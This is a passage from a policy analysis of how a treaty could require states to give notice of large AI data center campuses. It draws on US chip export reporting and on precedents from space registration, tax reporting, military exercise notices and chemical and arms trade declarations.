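- G42 and its cloud company Core42, for 270 days.

Nvidia can therefore ship chips for Stargate UAE without a licence if G42 receives them and OpenAI and Oracle are the only other end users. If a company not on the list were also an end user, Nvidia would need a licence, though A&O Shearman notes that BIS applies a presumption of approval to the UAE. Companies on the list are still subject to the worldwide limit on serving Chinese companies.

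The approval of G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). To stay on the list, they must become "U.S. companies" or apply for approval. If reincorporating in Delaware were enough, G42 could do so just to keep receiving chips, and its home state under an incorporation test would become the United States. Under a control test, its home state would still be the UAE, because Sheikh Tahnoun would still control it.

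Law firms describe the monthly report as a condition for skipping the licence in the five countries, but not as a condition of the UAE list. On that reading, a shipment to OpenAI in Johor would appear in a monthly report, but one to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi would not. The US government already knows about Stargate UAE, one of the largest AI campuses abroad, through its agreement with the UAE government. A treaty that only collected copies of the monthly reports would miss that campus.

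### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have limited

The Biden administration had planned a much broader system. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies were in the most favoured tier, arms-embargoed countries were in the most restricted, and most others, including the UAE and Malaysia, were in between. A customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

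The rule would also have limited where American companies placed their computing power. A large company could apply for a general authorisation to build in many countries without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, an American company had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States. It could put no more than a quarter outside the United States and its close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

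Under the 7 per cent limit, a company that wanted to own all the chips in the first phase of Stargate UAE would have needed the equivalent of about 3.6 million H100s worldwide. To know whether it was below 7 per cent in the UAE, a company would have had to count its chips in every country, and BIS would have needed to see that count to check the company's answer.

Companies never had to make it. Most of the requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the earlier one and set no such quotas. An American company can now put any share of its chips in Malaysia, provided the seller reports the shipments. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions recent remarks by President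 Trump about possible restrictions on American companies' data centers abroad, but it is unclear whether a policy will follow.

### How early the reports arrive

The monthly reports come too late to serve as advance notice, because chips usually arrive after the developer has signed the contracts and put up at least one building. A report triggered by chip shipments to Stargate UAE would probably have come a year or more after the partners announced the project.

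A licence application gives somewhat more warning, because the exporter has to file it before shipping. In the five countries, BIS may therefore learn of a Malaysian company's chips before they leave the factory, but receive the report on an American company's chips only after they have arrived. That makes sense for a government that trusts American buyers more and is trying to stop diversion to China, but less sense for a treaty meant to warn other states about large projects, many of which American companies will run.

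Drafters could improve the timing by requiring the supplier state to give notice when the chips are ordered. Buyers of tens of thousands of chips commonly commit months before delivery, and the seller then knows the customer and the quantity. The seller may not yet know which building the chips will go into, and customers sometimes cancel, so the supplier state would have to correct its notice later. This rule would still not cover a campus whose developer has the land and the power but has not chosen its chips.

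The reports would stay with the American government, as would the filings under the 2024 cluster proposal. American law generally keeps export licence applications confidential unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. A treaty could list the details that the United States must forward, such as the country, the number of chips and the buyer's ultimate parent.

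The other weakness is that the reports would not cover every data center. An American company's data center in France would normally produce no monthly report, because France is not one of the five countries. A Chinese company that filled a site in Johor with Huawei chips would have no American exporter to report it. A treaty that made supplier states give notice would therefore need China to report exports of Huawei chips in the same way. Otherwise, companies that wanted to avoid notice would have a reason to buy Chinese chips, and notices would cover less of the world's computing power as those chips improved.

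### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for making chips the subject of the report. A 100 MW data center may be full of AI chips or of the ordinary processors that TikTok reportedly uses at DayOne's sites, and it is easier to tell which from shipping records than from satellite photographs. The chips also determine what a site can do, within the limits set by its floor area and electricity supply.

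In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can detect AI chips, count them and deny them to particular buyers, and that only a few companies make the most advanced ones. They suggest an international registry of AI chips. At the start of the supply chain, a registry would need reports from far fewer companies than a system based on buildings, though buyers would have to report later sales.

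In the Speedmatrix case, a record of the chip sale would have named the company as the buyer, even if a notice about the building had named only the landlord. If Speedmatrix had moved its servers to another landlord's building, a chip registry could have been used to track them.

The American monthly report includes a product code and a quantity but no serial numbers, according to law firms' lists of its contents, so it can't distinguish new exports from transfers of chips already abroad. Suppose an exporter ships 10,000 H100s to an American company in Johor, which later transfers 2,500 of them to another American company in Penang. If both transactions appear in reports, an official who adds the quantities will get 12,500 chips. Serial numbers would show that 2,500 of those chips had been counted twice.

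Even a registry with serial numbers would depend on honest reports after the first sale. Nvidia knows who bought a chip from it but may not know who bought it second-hand, and a smuggler won't update the registry. An inspector might have to open thousands of servers to find a missing chip. Buildings are much harder to hide or move, and construction starts well before the chips arrive. For advance notice, it would be better to use the building to decide when the duty begins and the planned number of chips to decide whether the project is large enough to report. Shipping records could later confirm or correct that number.

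### Complaints about one-way disclosure

Supplier reports give the United States information about other countries' data centers without giving those countries anything in return. BIS can learn which companies in Malaysia receive American chips, but Malaysia has no right to see the monthly reports about its own territory. National Law Review also points out that the worldwide limit on Chinese customers doesn't apply to data centers in the United States. The limit would cover a Chinese company that rented chips in Johor but not one that rented the same chips in Virginia.

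China objected to this kind of control before the November rule. In January 2025 its commerce ministry said that the AI Diffusion Rule interfered with other countries' normal trade with China. That July, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a "backdoor", or hidden means of access. Nvidia denied it. China has an obvious interest in weakening American controls, but a government without that interest could also worry about hardware that reports its location to a foreign rival.

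Malaysia, which does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, also has a commercial grievance. If a Malaysian cloud company and an American one order the same servers for neighbouring buildings in Johor, the seller needs a licence for the Malaysian order and only has to report the American one. According to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), the UAE got better terms for some of its companies under a framework that committed it to matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Smaller countries may not be able to afford a similar bargain.

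The rule also puts pressure on host governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing among the possible consequences. A host therefore faces two risks, neither of which encourages frank reporting. It could expose its companies to penalties by giving Washington full information, or lose access to chips by withholding it.

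The United States can reasonably ask where sensitive chips are going, to guard against diversion, and can withhold information that could alert a company under investigation. Neither reason justifies keeping every routine shipment secret from the host government. Under a treaty, the United States could send Malaysia a copy of each report about chips bound for Malaysia, except those connected with an active investigation. Malaysian customs officers could then compare the reported quantities with their own import records. These reports would not cover data centers in Virginia and Texas, so the United States would also have to accept the duties of a host state if it wanted other hosts to see the exchange as fair.

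## Dividing the duty so that no campus goes unreported

Even if the host and home states have both joined the treaty, it has to specify which of them gives notice and what happens if neither does, because each may know things about a project that the other doesn't.

### Four rules

| Rule | Who files | Who is in breach if nobody files |
|---|---|---|
| One named state notifies | The state the treaty names, such as the host | That state |
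| Either may notify for both | Whichever state chooses to; one notice discharges the duty of both | Both, though each can blame the other |
| Both must notify | Each state, separately | Both |
| One notifies, the other has a fallback duty | The named state; the other only if the named state does not or cannot | The named state, and the other once its own duty has begun |

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes only the host state responsible. The rules for seabed mining can bind two sponsoring states at once. Letting either state notify for both is the rule most likely to leave a site unreported by accident, though it seems the least burdensome because it requires only one notice and lets the better-informed government write it.

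### Why "either may notify" can fail

Suppose, in a simple game theory model, that filing a notice lowers a state's payoff by 1, through staff time and lost confidentiality, and that a filed notice raises each of the two states' payoffs by 4, whoever files it. Each state would rather have the other file, but would file if it knew that the other would not.

Let *q* be the probability that the other state stays silent. A state that files gets 4 − 1 = 3 for certain. A state that stays silent gets 4 only if the other files, so on average it gets 4(1 − *q*). If filing were the better choice, both would always file, and then each would do better by staying silent. If silence were better, nobody would file, and each would do better by filing. The only stable outcome in which both states behave alike is the one where the two choices pay the same:

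4(1 − *q*) = 3, so *q* = 1/4.

Each state therefore gives no notice in a quarter of cases. Neither gives notice in 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of cases, or about 6 per cent. Among 160 campuses, 10 would go unreported, one state would report 60, and both would report 90.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, and it gets worse as more states can volunteer. If the supplier state could also notify for everyone, each of the three states would stay silent half the time, and 1/8 of sites would go unreported.

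The result depends on several assumptions:

- both states know about the site, and have the same costs and benefits;
- they decide at the same time, without talking to each other;
- they decide only once, with no reputation to protect;
- a second notice adds nothing to the first;
- nobody penalises them if the site goes unreported.

The 1/16 calculation shows only that two willing and well-informed governments can still leave a site unreported if the rule doesn't specify which of them must report it. It isn't a forecast, because governments do talk, and a phone call between Abu Dhabi and Washington could settle who reports Stargate UAE.

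The 4 is probably the least realistic number, because the host already knows about its own campus and most of the benefit of a notice goes to other countries. If a notice were worth less than 1 to each of the two states, neither would ever file. If the host wanted secrecy because it feared sanctions or an attack, and this raised the burden of filing from 1 to 3, each state would stay silent three quarters of the time and 9/16 of sites would go unreported.

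A penalty would make unreported sites rarer but not eliminate them. If each state lost 6 whenever a site went unreported, the chance that each doesn't file would fall to 1/10 and the unreported share to 1/100. A treaty that names one state works better, because it selects one of the game's two other stable outcomes, in which one state always files and the other never does. The named state gets 3, the same as its average under the "either" rule, and the other gets 4, so neither is worse off.

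### What a second duty adds

Naming one state to give notice keeps the host and home states from waiting for each other to do it, but the named state can still miss a project. Its officials may not recognise a data center as an AI site, or a company may lie to them. If both states must give notice, recipients have a second chance to learn of the project.

Suppose the host misses 30 per cent of sites and the home state misses 20 per cent. These rates are invented, since no such system exists to measure. If a miss by one state does not change the chance of a miss by the other, 6 per cent of sites go unreported (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). At worst, the host also misses every site that the home state misses, and 20 per cent go unreported.

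| Out of 100 campuses | Independent failures | Failures that coincide as far as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both states report | 56 | 70 |
| Only the host reports | 14 | 0 |
| Only the home state reports | 24 | 10 |
| Neither reports | 6 | 20 |

In the last column, the host's duty adds no coverage, because the home state alone would also have missed 20. So a second duty helps only to the extent that it fails in different cases from the first.

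There is some reason to expect the two governments to miss different campuses when they miss them by accident. A Malaysian planning officer learns of a campus from a permit and an American official from a company's head office, so a form lost in one office doesn't affect the other. But a tenant that rents through a chain of resellers can hide from both governments, and both may want to keep a military project quiet. Suppose the governments deliberately conceal 10 of the 100 campuses together, and their remaining failures are independent. The host then misses 20 of the other 90 and the home state misses 10, so both miss about 2 of those. About 12 campuses go unreported, twice the 6 expected if all the failures were independent.

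A fallback duty can reach the same coverage with less paperwork. If host and home states miss campuses independently, two full duties would produce 150 notices for 100 campuses, 70 from hosts and 80 from home states. Under a fallback rule, hosts would still file 70, but home states would file only for the 24 campuses they knew about that the hosts had missed, for a total of 94 notices. Home states must be able to see when a host hasn't filed, so the treaty body would need to keep a list that both can read. Fallback notices would also come later, and most campuses would have no second notice to check the first against.

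### Space objects and joint choice

Satellites often have ties to several states. A company in one country may order a launch from a company in another, whose rocket takes off from a third. The Registration Convention, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974, counts all three countries as "launching States". It defines a launching State as one that launches an object or procures its launch, or one whose territory or facility is used for the launch (United Nations, 1979). A similar definition for data centers would include the UAE for Stargate UAE, because the campus is on its territory. It would also include the United States if it counted orders by private companies.

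A launching state must enter a space object in its own register. If the object has several launching states, the United Nations text requires them to "jointly determine which one of them shall register" it. The chosen state then sends the UN a short description, including the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's general function. The launching states can make separate agreements about jurisdiction over the object, according to the copy published by NTI, an American security research group. So a state can agree to register a satellite without settling every question about who controls it.

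This is a version of the rule that names one state, but here the states choose which one case by case. It suits projects with unusual combinations of owners. But the convention sets no deadline for the choice and names no default state if the governments disagree or never discuss it. In 2007 the General Assembly tried to fill part of that gap. It recommended that, without a prior agreement, the state whose territory or facility hosted the launch should contact the others to start the discussion. It did not ask the host to register the object if the discussion failed.

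Wikipedia's *Registration Convention* lists 78 parties as of January 2026. The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs, which keeps the central register, has in recent years reported that states have registered nearly 90 per cent of satellites and other spacecraft. That is a respectable record for a treaty with no inspectors, but it is weak evidence of how well it works to let states choose jointly who registers an object, because objects go unregistered for several reasons. Some launching states never settled who should register an object, while others acted alone and neglected to register it, or had not joined the convention.

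The treaty also works very badly when a company takes over a satellite already in orbit. In 2003 the Netherlands told the UN that it was not a launching state for satellites that a Dutch company, New Skies Satellites, had taken over in orbit, though it accepted responsibility for their operation. It had a good case under the treaty's text, because the definition of a launching state depends only on the launch. If a treaty on data centers copied that definition, the duty to give notice would depend only on who commissioned the building, and the home state of a tenant that moved in later would have no duty.

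### Tax reports and local filing

Tax authorities use a fallback duty for reports on multinational companies. A country-by-country report lists a group's revenue, profit, tax, employees and tangible assets in every country where it operates, so that officials can see whether it books its profits where it does its business. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, set the standard. It applies to groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million, according to *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country by country reporting* (2025).

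The ultimate parent files the report with the tax office of its home state, which sends it to the other countries that are entitled to it. This is a home-state rule. The fallback is called local filing, in which a subsidiary gives the report directly to the tax office of the country where it operates. Under the European Union version, a member state can require this in three situations:

- the parent has no duty to file in its own state;
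- the parent's state has a general agreement to share tax information with the member state, but no working agreement to exchange these reports by the deadline;
- the parent's state has committed a "systemic failure", which means that it has an exchange agreement but has suspended the exchange or persistently failed to send reports.

A group can also avoid many separate local filings through surrogate filing, in which another of its companies files in place of the parent. The OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) covers this option. Many countries require a local subsidiary to tell its tax office which company in the group will file, and where. This requirement is worth copying for data centers, because if an American tenant in Johor had to tell Malaysia that its parent would report to Washington, Malaysian officials would know which government to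 ask when no notice came.

Viet Nam, which does not use the OECD's form of local filing, requires a subsidiary to obtain a copy of the report its foreign parent has to file at home and to be ready to hand it over, subject to exceptions (the OECD's *Country-specific information on Country-by-Country reporting implementation*). A host could similarly require a data center's local operator to keep a copy of whatever its parent had filed abroad. The host would then depend less on the home state's willingness to pass the notice on.

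The system has spread widely. As of April 2025, over 120 of the 142 jurisdictions the OECD reviewed had introduced filing laws, which cover almost all groups above the revenue threshold. That number was up from 115 a year earlier, and 101 jurisdictions had agreements for exchanging reports, up from 93, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025). The OECD has since released a 2026 compilation, according to the tax news service Orbitax.

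These figures cover laws and agreements, so they don't show how many reports were accurate or how many reached every tax office entitled to them. The OECD counted more than 4,900 exchange relationships between pairs of countries. Since 142 jurisdictions can form 10,011 pairs, at most about half were connected. Many of the missing links may not matter, because a country with no large multinationals has no reports to send. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* explains that such countries can opt out of the review if they confirm that they have no resident parent above the threshold and will not require local filing. A data center treaty could similarly accept a one-line annual statement from states whose companies build no data centers abroad.

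The Tax Justice Network (2017), a campaign group, objected that the OECD's limits on local filing penalise countries that want the report but have no information agreement with the parent's state, which is probably a rich one. Under the second condition in the European list, a country with a general agreement but no working exchange can demand the report locally, while a country with neither may be unable to if the parent already files at home. The fallback therefore fails for the countries with the weakest ties to the home state. A data center treaty should let the host act whenever it has not received a notice, whatever the reason.

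The larger difference between tax reporting and data center notice is timing. A multinational normally has twelve months after the end of its financial year to file, and a tax office can still use a late report. "Persistent failure" takes years to establish, and by then a developer could have built several campuses. A fallback duty to give advance notice would have to begin on a fixed date, as soon as one notice was missing.

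### Military exercises and the host's own duty

The Vienna Document, a set of rules on military openness, puts duties on both states. It was agreed by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include the United States, Russia and almost all of Europe. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) notes that the rules are politically binding, so a state that breaks them does not break a treaty.

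Members must announce large land exercises in writing at least 42 days ahead. In the 1999 edition, published by the OSCE (2005), the thresholds include 9,000 troops or 250 battle tanks. Paragraph 39 requires the host state to give notice "even if the forces of that State are not engaged in the activity". The host's duty "will not relieve other participating States of their obligation" if their own involvement reaches the notifiable level.

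The condition at the end makes a visitor's duty depend on the size of its own contingent, while the host must give notice of every large exercise. If 12,000 American troops exercised in Germany, both countries would have to give notice. If 5,000 American and 5,000 French troops exercised there together, only Germany would, because the total is above 9,000 but neither visitor's contingent is. The notice lists the troops of each state involved, so the smaller contingents still appear in it.

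States adopted the practice quickly. A predecessor agreement, signed in Stockholm, took effect in 1987. For that year, the Soviet Union and its allies announced at least 31 military exercises, NATO members announced 19, and neutral and nonaligned countries announced five (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

The worst failure came in early 2022, when Russian troops gathered in Belarus for a joint exercise called Union Resolve. *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* (Liang, 2025) puts their number at nearly 30,000, more than three times the threshold for notification. Belarus therefore had a duty to notify as the host, and Russia had a duty of its own. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (14 February 2022) maintained that the exercise was below the thresholds and that Belarus had shared information voluntarily.

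Lithuania disagreed, pointing out that a Belarusian general had announced that almost all of his country's armed forces would take part alongside Russian units. At the meeting on 16 February, Lithuania complained that Belarus's answers were unsatisfactory and that Russia had not come (OSCE, *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council*, 2022). Russia invaded Ukraine eight days later, partly from Belarus. The US State Department (2025) still lists Belarus's failure to give notice of the Russian forces concentrated on its territory as unresolved.

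This case is in the last column of the table of failures. Both states were silent for the same reason, so their overlapping duties gave other governments no information. The rules did give Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia a number to cite and a meeting at which to demand answers. That helped show that the two states had failed to report, but other governments had to learn about the troops from other sources.

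In 2025 the overlap worked better. Russia had stopped implementing the Vienna Document in March 2022, but Belarus told other OSCE members as early as 2024 about Zapad 2025, a joint exercise planned for that September, according to an official quoted by Belarus.by (2025). Chatham House's *Zapad 2025* (2025) reports that Belarus first expected around 13,000 troops on its territory and later halved the number. Belarus then no longer had to invite observers, but it invited all OSCE members anyway. A host can therefore report a joint project after its partner has stopped reporting. Belarus also had a political reason to look open that year, so the case is better evidence of its interests than of how well the rule works.

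Thresholds are the other weak point. The Kyiv Independent reported that, according to Western observers, Russia has split one large exercise into several smaller ones to stay outside the rules. A developer could split a campus the same way by applying for each building separately, which is another reason to set the threshold for the whole cluster.

Outright refusal is less common. The State Department judged that four members, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Russia and Uzbekistan, or 7 per cent of the membership, did not adhere to the Vienna Document in 2024. But gaps can last for years. Kyrgyzstan, for example, has sent no annual military data since 2014. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) proposes using the document as a model for openness about military AI. A commercial campus is easier to fit into that model in one respect, because it doesn't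 move as an army does.

### Three clauses and a late tenant

Each of the three models can become a clause on AI campuses. The drafts below use 50 MW of power for AI chips as a placeholder threshold.

From the Registration Convention:

> The host state or the home state shall give notice of each planned AI campus of 50 MW or more before construction begins. If they are different states, they shall jointly decide which of them gives notice.

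From country-by-country reporting:

> The operator's home state shall give notice of each planned AI campus of 50 MW or more before construction begins. The host state shall give notice instead if the home state does not require its companies to report, has no working arrangement to share the notice, or has persistently failed to share such notices.

From the Vienna Document:

> The host state shall give notice of each planned AI campus of 50 MW or more on its territory at least 42 days before construction begins, even if none of its companies takes part. The home state shall also give notice if its companies' planned share reaches 50 MW.

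Suppose, as a test case, that a Malaysian developer gets permission for a 100 MW building in January 2027, before it has a customer. Construction starts on 1 April 2027, an American AI company leases 80 MW in January 2028, and the chips arrive in June 2028. "Operator" here means the company that runs the computing equipment.

| Clause | Before construction | When the American company signs |
|---|---|---|
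| Joint choice | Malaysia gives notice, as the only state involved | No new duty, because the choice belonged to the construction stage |
| Home state with local fallback | Nobody gives notice, because there is no operator and no home state has failed | The United States owes a notice whose deadline passed nine months earlier |
| Host and home state | Malaysia gives notice by 18 February 2027 | The United States has a large enough share, but its deadline has also passed |

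The tax model fails most seriously when no operator has signed for a building, because there is then no home state to give notice. A multinational always has a parent when its report falls due, so the tax rules never needed a provision for a missing home state. Drafters could repair the clause by adding a fourth condition requiring the host to give notice if no operator has signed by the time construction is due to start. The home-state rule would then become a host-state rule for every building put up without a tenant.

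Letting the two states jointly choose which one reports would get the building reported but not its user. The 2007 General Assembly resolution offers a partial remedy by suggesting that the state of registry report the new owner or operator after a satellite changes hands. Malaysia could likewise send an update naming the American tenant. If the two governments then wanted the United States to take over the reporting, the treaty would have to keep Malaysia responsible until they agreed on the transfer. Otherwise, the campus would have no reporting state during the talks.

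The Vienna model needs the smallest repair, and the document itself suggests one. When commanders start an exercise without warning their own troops, the 42-day deadline does not apply, and the state must notify when the troops begin. For a campus, the equivalent moment is the signing of the lease:

> A state that becomes a home state after construction begins shall give notice within 14 days of the contract and before any chips arrive. The host state shall update its notice within the same period.

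Under this addition, if a lease were signed on 10 January 2028, the United States would give notice and Malaysia would update its own notice by 24 January, more than four months before the chips arrived. The American notice would still come about eleven months after Malaysia's original one, because the United States had nothing to report until the lease was signed.

The clause adds up the shares of all companies from the same state, so the United States would have to give notice if two American companies leased 40 MW each. But if an American, a Singaporean and a Chinese company leased about 33 MW each, none of their states would have to. Malaysia's update would then be the only notice to name the tenants, so it should list each tenant's share, as the Vienna notice lists each state's troops.

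Finally, Malaysia might never have reported the building. The American company would probably be the first to tell a second government about it. The United States could check the treaty body's list when the lease was signed. If the list had no entry for that address, the American notice should cover the whole 100 MW, including the 20 MW that the company did not rent.

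## Matching two notices about the same campus

If the host and home states both give notice, other governments receive two notices about one campus. A government that thinks they describe two sites will count the capacity twice. If it knows there is only one site but expects the figures to agree, it may suspect concealment when they differ, even if both states have told the truth.

### A 500 MW connection and a 300 MW tenant

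Suppose Malaysia reports a campus in Johor with a 500 MW grid connection, and the United States reports that an American tenant will run 300 MW of computing equipment there. An analyst might add the figures and get 800 MW, 60 per cent more than the connection can supply, or compare them and conclude that the United States has left out 200 MW.

Both analysts are wrong, because the two states measured different things. A grid connection has to cover cooling and electrical losses as well as the computers. If total site power is 1.25 times the computing load, the 500 MW connection can support 500 ÷ 1.25 = 400 MW of computing, with the other 100 MW going to cooling and losses. The American tenant accounts for 300 MW of the computing, so the remaining 100 MW of computing capacity belongs to other users or is unused.

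The result depends heavily on the ratio. At a ratio of 1.1, the site could support about 455 MW of computing and leave 155 MW for others. At 1.6, it could support 312.5 MW, nearly all of which the American tenant would use. The host's notice should therefore state the ratio the developer designed for, especially in hot countries, where cooling may need more power.

The two figures don't have to be equal, but the tenants have to fit inside the site:

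1.25 × (all the computing load that home states report) ≤ total site power.

For the American tenant, the left side is 375 MW, so the notices are consistent. If the United States had reported 450 MW, the left side would be 562.5 MW and officials would have good reason to ask questions. The mismatch could still have an innocent explanation, such as a gas plant on the campus, so the host should report all the power available to the site as well as the grid connection.

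This test cannot find a tenant that nobody reports, because a secret user of the last 100 MW would not push the total over the limit. The host should also say how much of the remaining capacity it believes is leased, and to whom.

### What each notice has to contain

The best guide to why two notices might not match comes from trade in chemicals. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare how much of each listed chemical they import and export. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, compares the importer's figures with the exporter's. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the usual causes of mismatches. *MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Stimson Center, an American research group, adds others learned from governments and industry. Most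 of these causes have a close equivalent for data centers.

| Field | What goes wrong with chemicals | What could go wrong with a campus |
|---|---|---|
| Shared site identifier | A state enters the wrong chemical | One state uses the landlord's name for the site, the other the tenant's project name |
| Coordinates | A state names a country the goods only passed through | A notice gives the tenant's office address |
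| Units | A state writes tonnes instead of kilograms | One state reports grid power, the other computing load |
| Reporting date | Goods leave in December and arrive in January | One figure is older than an expansion |
| Stage of the project | A state counts a permit for a shipment that the company later cancelled | One state reports the first phase, the other the whole plan |
| Role of each named company | A company reports where the parties to the contract are, not where the goods went | One state names the landlord, the other the tenant |

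The identifier matters most. A treaty body could issue a number when it receives the first notice, and the second state would quote it. Buildings would need their own numbers under the campus number, because two states may report the same thing at different levels of detail. In one of the OPCW's examples, one state declares an export of 58 tonnes of a mixture, and the other declares the same shipment as imports of its two ingredients, 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The totals agree, but the comparison produces three discrepancies, one for the mixture and one for each ingredient. The same would happen if Malaysia reported a campus and the United States reported two buildings inside it.

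Coordinates help when the second state does not know the number. They also prevent two neighbouring campuses from being mistaken for one. They have to be precise, since a tenth of a degree of latitude is about 11 km and several Johor sites could lie within that distance. The treaty body would need the exact location even if other governments saw only the district.

A power figure in a notice needs a label saying what it measures. It also needs a clear number format, because "1,500" means one and a half in some countries and one thousand five hundred in others. A treaty could require each notice to give power in whole megawatts, with no separators, and to state whether the figure is total site power or computing load.

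Both states also have to apply the size threshold the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies its trade declaration threshold to the national total, but some governments apply it to each trading company. In one OPCW example, the exporting state therefore declares 1.2 tonnes and the importing state 2.6 tonnes of the same trade. If a home state made this mistake with a 50 MW threshold for data centers, it would report a 60 MW tenant but omit two 40 MW tenants in the same building, leaving 80 of the 140 MW out of its notice.

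### Confirmation on request in the nuclear system

Under Article 2.a(ix) of the nuclear Additional Protocol, a state that exports certain specialised equipment or non-nuclear material for nuclear use routinely tells the IAEA what it sent, how much, when, and where the recipient will use it. The importing state confirms this information only if the IAEA asks.

States report their exports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and file a nil report if they had none, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2020), a fact sheet from the US National Nuclear Security Administration. The nil report lets the IAEA distinguish a state with no exports from one that forgot to file.

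This design avoids most mismatches because the importer answers a specific question about one shipment. For the Johor campus, Malaysia would report the site and name the American tenant, and the treaty body would ask the United States to confirm the tenant's 300 MW. The United States would not file a separate total that someone could add to Malaysia's by mistake.

The drawback of confirmation on request is that the IAEA can ask an importer only about exports it already knows of. Similarly, if Malaysia missed the campus, nobody would ask the United States about it, and the treaty would lose the extra coverage that a second duty to notify is meant to provide. Confirmation on request is therefore better for checking a notice than for replacing the home state's duty.

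### Mismatches in chemical trade

Under the chemical system, both sides are supposed to report, and their figures usually disagree. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of chemicals on the convention's second and third lists, according to OPCW (2025). Of these, 807 were above the declaration threshold, and 567 of those, or 70 per cent, showed discrepancies, involving 89 states.

Small differences do not explain this. According to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022), the OPCW counts a discrepancy only if one side declares nothing or the gap is larger than the declaration threshold. That threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals.

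The rate has hardly improved. Vestergaard and colleagues calculate that it was between 66 and 74 per cent in every year from 2017 to 2022. They give 75 per cent for 2023, using a figure the OPCW sent them in January 2025. The OPCW's later report implies 70 per cent, possibly because states had corrected some declarations. In 2008 the convention's members agreed on what "import" and "export" mean in declarations, partly to reduce mismatches, as the WTO notes, but mismatches are still common.

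Resolving a discrepancy is slow. Governments declare the previous year's trade in the first quarter, and the OPCW tells them about mismatches in the summer. The governments then question their companies and contact each other, sometimes through embassies. Vestergaard and colleagues found that this can take several months to more than a year, and that some governments never receive an answer. A developer could finish much of a data center in that time.

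Reports match much more often for the most dangerous chemicals, those on the first list. States declared 29 transfers of them for 2023, and both the sending and receiving states reported 28 of these. Only small amounts move, and states notify the OPCW of transfers in advance. Officials can therefore compare two reports of one shipment, whereas for the other lists they compare yearly totals that may combine the trade of dozens of companies.

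An AI campus has more in common with a first-list transfer. It is a single large object, few exist, and both states would report it before it operates. The 28 of 29 figure is one year's result from a small and tightly regulated trade, so a data center treaty may not do as well. But the result suggests that asking two governments to report does not have to produce a 70 per cent mismatch rate.

### Mismatches in the UN arms register

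The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which dates from 1991, asks states to report their exports and imports of major weapons each year. Participation is voluntary. In *Ukraine. Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), the UN's disarmament office calls this two-sided reporting a "built-in verification mechanism" but concedes that not all reported transfers match.

Even when both the exporting and importing states submitted reports to the UN arms register for 2017, most of their entries did not match. *Reporting to the United Nations Register of Conventional Arms for 2017* (Wezeman 2019) compared the two sides' entries line by line. Exporters reported 306 lines, but only 81 concerned buyers that had also submitted a report, and 20 of those (about 25 per cent) matched. Importers reported 53 lines from suppliers that had submitted a report, and the same 20 matches made up 38 per cent of them. The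 test was lenient, since it counted numbers that differed by 25 per cent as a match.

An earlier comparison by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute where Wezeman works, used the first reports for 2014. It found 50 cases in which both countries had submitted a report. The figures agreed exactly in 5 cases and differed in 6. In the other 39, one of the two countries had left out the transfer.

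Two states' reports can differ partly because the states define a transfer differently. The United States does not report weapons it leases to other countries, because it still owns them, but the recipients often do. Rented computing power could cause the same disagreement, because a host state might list a tenant company while the tenant's home state decides that the company acquired nothing.

An honest discrepancy between two reports can also look like deceit. Britain reported the export of 8 Typhoon combat aircraft for 2014, but BAE Systems, the manufacturer, said it had delivered 11 to Saudi Arabia. The British government explained that it reports a yearly average based on export licences that last several years. Anyone who did not know this could have thought Britain was hiding three aircraft. A field for marking each figure as an average, a plan or an actual delivery would have made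 the reason for the difference clear.

### Is a second notice worth the trouble?

Supporters of duplicate notices can argue that a second report makes lying harder. A host that wanted to hide half a campus would need the home state to leave out the same half or not know about it. Supporters can also argue that officials can delete a duplicate once they find it, but cannot recover a report that nobody filed.

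The value of the check depends on how often honest notices disagree. As an invented example, take 100 campuses with two notices each, and suppose that in 4 of them one state is concealing capacity and the comparison reveals it. If honest pairs disagreed as often as the large chemical transfers do, about 67 of the other 96 would also disagree, and officials would have to investigate about 71 cases to find the 4 real ones. If honest pairs disagreed as rarely as first-list transfers do, there would be about 3 false alarms, and officials would have about 7 cases to investigate.

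In the first case, 142 governments would have to reply before anyone could pick out the 4 that mattered, and officials might reasonably stop taking alarms seriously. In the second, only 14 would have to reply, and most alarms would be real. Duplicate notices are therefore worth requiring only if both states use the same fields.

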